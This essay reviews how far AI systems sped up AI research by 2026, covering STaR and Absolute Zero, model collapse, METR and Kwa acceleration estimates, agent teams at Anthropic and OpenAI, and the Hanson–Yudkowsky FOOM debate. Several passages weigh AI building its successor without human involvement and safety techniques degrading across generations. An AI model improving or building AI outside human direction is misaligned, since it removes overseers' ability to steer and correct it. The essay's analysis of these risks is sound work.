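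A model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training works by showing the model an example, measuring its error, and nudging every weight in the direction that would have reduced it. Engineers understand this rule well, but neither they nor the models can pick out the weights responsible for an ability such as planning and replace them with better ones.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think this is a serious obstacle. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), they start from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann believed that below some level of complexity, machines can build only simpler ones, and that above it, they can build machines at least as complex as themselves. His self-copying machine contained a description of itself, which it used as a plan.

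Zhang and colleagues argue that to improve itself completely and independently, an AI must similarly be able to simulate its own workings and use the simulation to choose changes. They find that current models can monitor themselves to some degree but have neither full access to their own structure nor the authority to change it.

Their argument concerns an AI that improves itself without help. AI companies can make progress without meeting that condition, just as natural selection improved brains without a description of how brains work. They only have to train a new model and see whether it is more capable.

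So the picture from 2008 only partly fits. AI systems do help to design minds, which farmers and scientists never did, but they usually improve their successors rather than themselves. This is closer to the human counterpart Byrnes described, early humans breeding cleverer descendants, than to a program rewriting itself in memory. However, a new generation of AI takes months to produce instead of twenty years, and it can start work as soon as training ends.

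### Models that learn from models

Cultural improvement can change a model's weights without changing its design. In the STaR method (2022), a language model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers. The developers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, train the model on it, and repeat. One model trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60% when trained on the answers alone.

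STaR contains a feedback loop, because a better model solves more problems and so produces more training data for the next round. The loop slows as the model runs out of problems it can learn from. Absolute Zero (2025) avoids that shortage by having a model set its own programming problems, which a computer checks by running the code. This resembles how AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. The method is better suited to programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answers, than to questions about which research is worth doing.

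Without such a check, learning from AI output can make models worse. Zhang and colleagues cite research on "model collapse", in which successive models trained on one another's writing lose variety. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare fact, and a model writes a thousand new documents, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, in which case a model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact. Small human populations can lose knowledge in a similar way, as the Tasmanians did when they lost the ability to make bone tools.

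Small errors can build up too as AI systems train their successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supposes in *Automating AI Research* that a training technique for keeping these systems well behaved is 99.9% accurate in each generation. Its accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500.

Human culture and AI development both need ways to select good ideas. Human culture uses experiments, competition and criticism, while AI developers use tests and human review. Zhang and colleagues report that models that revise their answers without outside feedback stop improving after a few rounds and often get worse, which supports Byrnes's point about the need for selection.

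### Teams of agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared what they found.

The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 worth of computing, or $22.50 an hour. If the researchers each worked a forty-hour week, the agents spent ten times as long on the problem. The experiment therefore shows that a company can buy a great deal of extra research quickly, but not that an agent achieves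 more per hour than a person.

The best methods did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. The agents themselves also did not change, so their success did not make them better at research.

Teams like this have so far gained more from numbers than from specialization. Most of their members are copies of one general model with different instructions, whereas a human specialist has spent years learning a trade. The copies are more like the extra people that farming made possible than the networks of specialists that Hanson credits for the Industrial Revolution. If agents find ways to make agents cheaper, they will restart an old loop inside a company, in which a larger population produces more ideas and those ideas support a still larger population.

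### Inside the laboratories

The AI companies themselves are the largest self-improvement loop. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that staff added to the company's software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much, an estimate Anthropic also considers somewhat too high.

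Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR estimated what eight times as much code means for research output. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI has not helped with the other half. In a standard economic model, research output is then the square root of code output multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code therefore gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much output per researcher.

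Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which depend on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula in which the pace of research is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55, so multiplying output per researcher by 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. The table applies the same steps to the two previous quarters, holding computing power constant.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Implied output per researcher | Implied pace of research |
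|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

These figures could easily be too high. AI-written code may be longer than necessary, and people may ask for programs that weren't worth writing before. Allowing for such problems, Kwa prefers an estimate of 2.5 for output per researcher, but some of his colleagues disagree with his method. The figures could also be too low, because AI helps with more than code.

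METR staff later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark index behind this estimate had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other companies' models.

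METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help and was twice as fast with it, so AI's own contribution was a factor of about 1.7, close to Kwa's result. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates rest on a good deal of judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

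Yudkowsky's guess about Intel implied that computers from ten years in the future would speed up chip design by only about 6%. At Anthropic, AI seems to have sped up research by something like 70%. The feedback is therefore much stronger than in the chip industry he had in mind, where people only used the machines they were improving, but far weaker than in his hypothetical case of engineers who run on their own chips.

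OpenAI's figures also show rapid change. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 worth of computing a day to run agents, and those in the top tenth used $7,000 or more. Agent use therefore varies widely even within one company, and some of the possible speed-up may not come until people change their habits.

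Days of agent work measure effort, and an agent can work for a day and achieve nothing. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI found in November that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. If a company needs all these kinds of work, people will spend more and more of their time on the kinds that agents do badly.

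### Choosing what to try

AI performs best when someone else has set the goal. For each new model, Anthropic measures how much it can speed up a program that trains a small language model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a small-scale analogue of genetic improvement, but the goal was fixed and each attempt could be judged by timing the program.

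Research also requires deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

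These figures suggest that Claude's judgement is improving, but they don't show that it is better than people's, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. Better judgement could speed up research, because a system that needed half as many experiments to learn the same thing would get twice as much out of the same chips. In the formula that Kwa uses, doubling computing power makes research about 1.4 times as fast.

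Choosing goals is still harder for AI than choosing the next step. Anthropic reports that Claude remains far behind people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. People are better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

AI may eventually acquire this kind of judgement, as Anthropic says it did the ability to explain jokes. Until then, people have to make these choices, and the loop can't run faster than they can make them.

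### A lossy loop or a closed one

Nathan Lambert, who trains openly available language models, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI has become central to AI development but that friction prevents runaway improvement. Adding agents produces more repeated work, machines can do only a narrow range of research alone, and companies have to divide limited computing power among competing projects. Each round of improvement therefore contributes less to the next than it might have.

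Clark thinks there is an over 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI could build its own successor without any human involvement. In his view, AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Researchers usually make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat, and he thinks AI can already do most of that work.

He supports this with a series of tests that AI systems quickly mastered. One of the most relevant, PostTrainBench, tests a simple form of building AI, in which an AI tries to make a small language model more useful after its basic training. By April 2026, the best AI systems scored 25% to 28%, roughly half the 51% scored by versions that human experts had trained. But training the largest models costs far more and leaves less room for failed attempts.

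Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if AI never learned to choose research directions, because each person would direct much more work. That is a good argument for a large speed-up but a weaker one for continued acceleration, because once machines do everything except choose the direction, making them faster no longer helps much. Further gains would have to come from helping people choose better, automating the choice, or making each experiment more valuable.

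Whether progress accelerates or dies down depends on how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to after friction. Suppose the number would be 1.5 without friction. If friction removes a quarter of these improvements, about 1.1 remain and progress still accelerates, but if it removes half, 0.75 remain and progress dies down. Lambert and Clark can therefore agree about every source of friction and still disagree about the outcome. Nobody has measured the number that remains after friction for a whole AI company, and it can't be calculated from the one-off speed-ups that companies report.

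No leading company says its AI can build better AI without human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to scale up a system. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its figures for code and experiments.

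### The predictions of 2008

During their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller predictions that people can check without waiting for superintelligence. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the LessWrong writer 1a3orn went through them and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. The table gives some of the main points, with an update to late 2026.

| Question | Position in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
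|---|---|---|
| Would hand-written facts, as in Lenat's Cyc, lead to general intelligence? | Yudkowsky was right to say no | Unchanged |
| Would AI arrive before working copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky was right to expect it | Unchanged, and by a wider margin |
| Would clever algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Evidence against Yudkowsky | Still against him, though AI now helps to find better algorithms |
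| Would advances in one AI project help others? | Evidence for Hanson | Still for him, though companies hide more |
| Would AI speed up its own development? | Little evidence | Yes, by a moderate amount so far |

The last row shows the most important change. Recursive self-improvement now exists, and it is strong enough for outside evaluators to detect. In 2023, a sceptic could still call it a theory about machines that did not exist. Yudkowsky was right that AI's part in designing AI would become a distinct driver of AI progress.

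He was less successful in predicting its form. He imagined a program that understood its own code and would either stall or explode. The acceleration in 2026 was perhaps twofold, spread over a year, and took place inside companies with thousands of staff and enormous numbers of chips. This counts against his view that anything between a flatline and an explosion was very unlikely. It doesn't refute him, because a process with a strong feedback loop can look moderate at first, and he never said that the systems leading up to a foom would improve in the same way.

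Hanson predicted the scale of the effort well, because progress has taken many people, a lot of money and many small improvements. He was less accurate about the type of machine, since he expected brain emulations to arrive first and thought Cyc's approach plausible. His estimate of less than 1% was for a single hand-coded AI, and nobody now builds leading AI systems by hand-coding their abilities. Neither man gave a probability for the different case of an AI company with a large workforce of trained models.

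Gains are also less certain to keep spreading than they were in 2023. The leading models still come from several companies, as Hanson would expect. But Anthropic told METR that it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that keeping this information secret will slow its rivals down.
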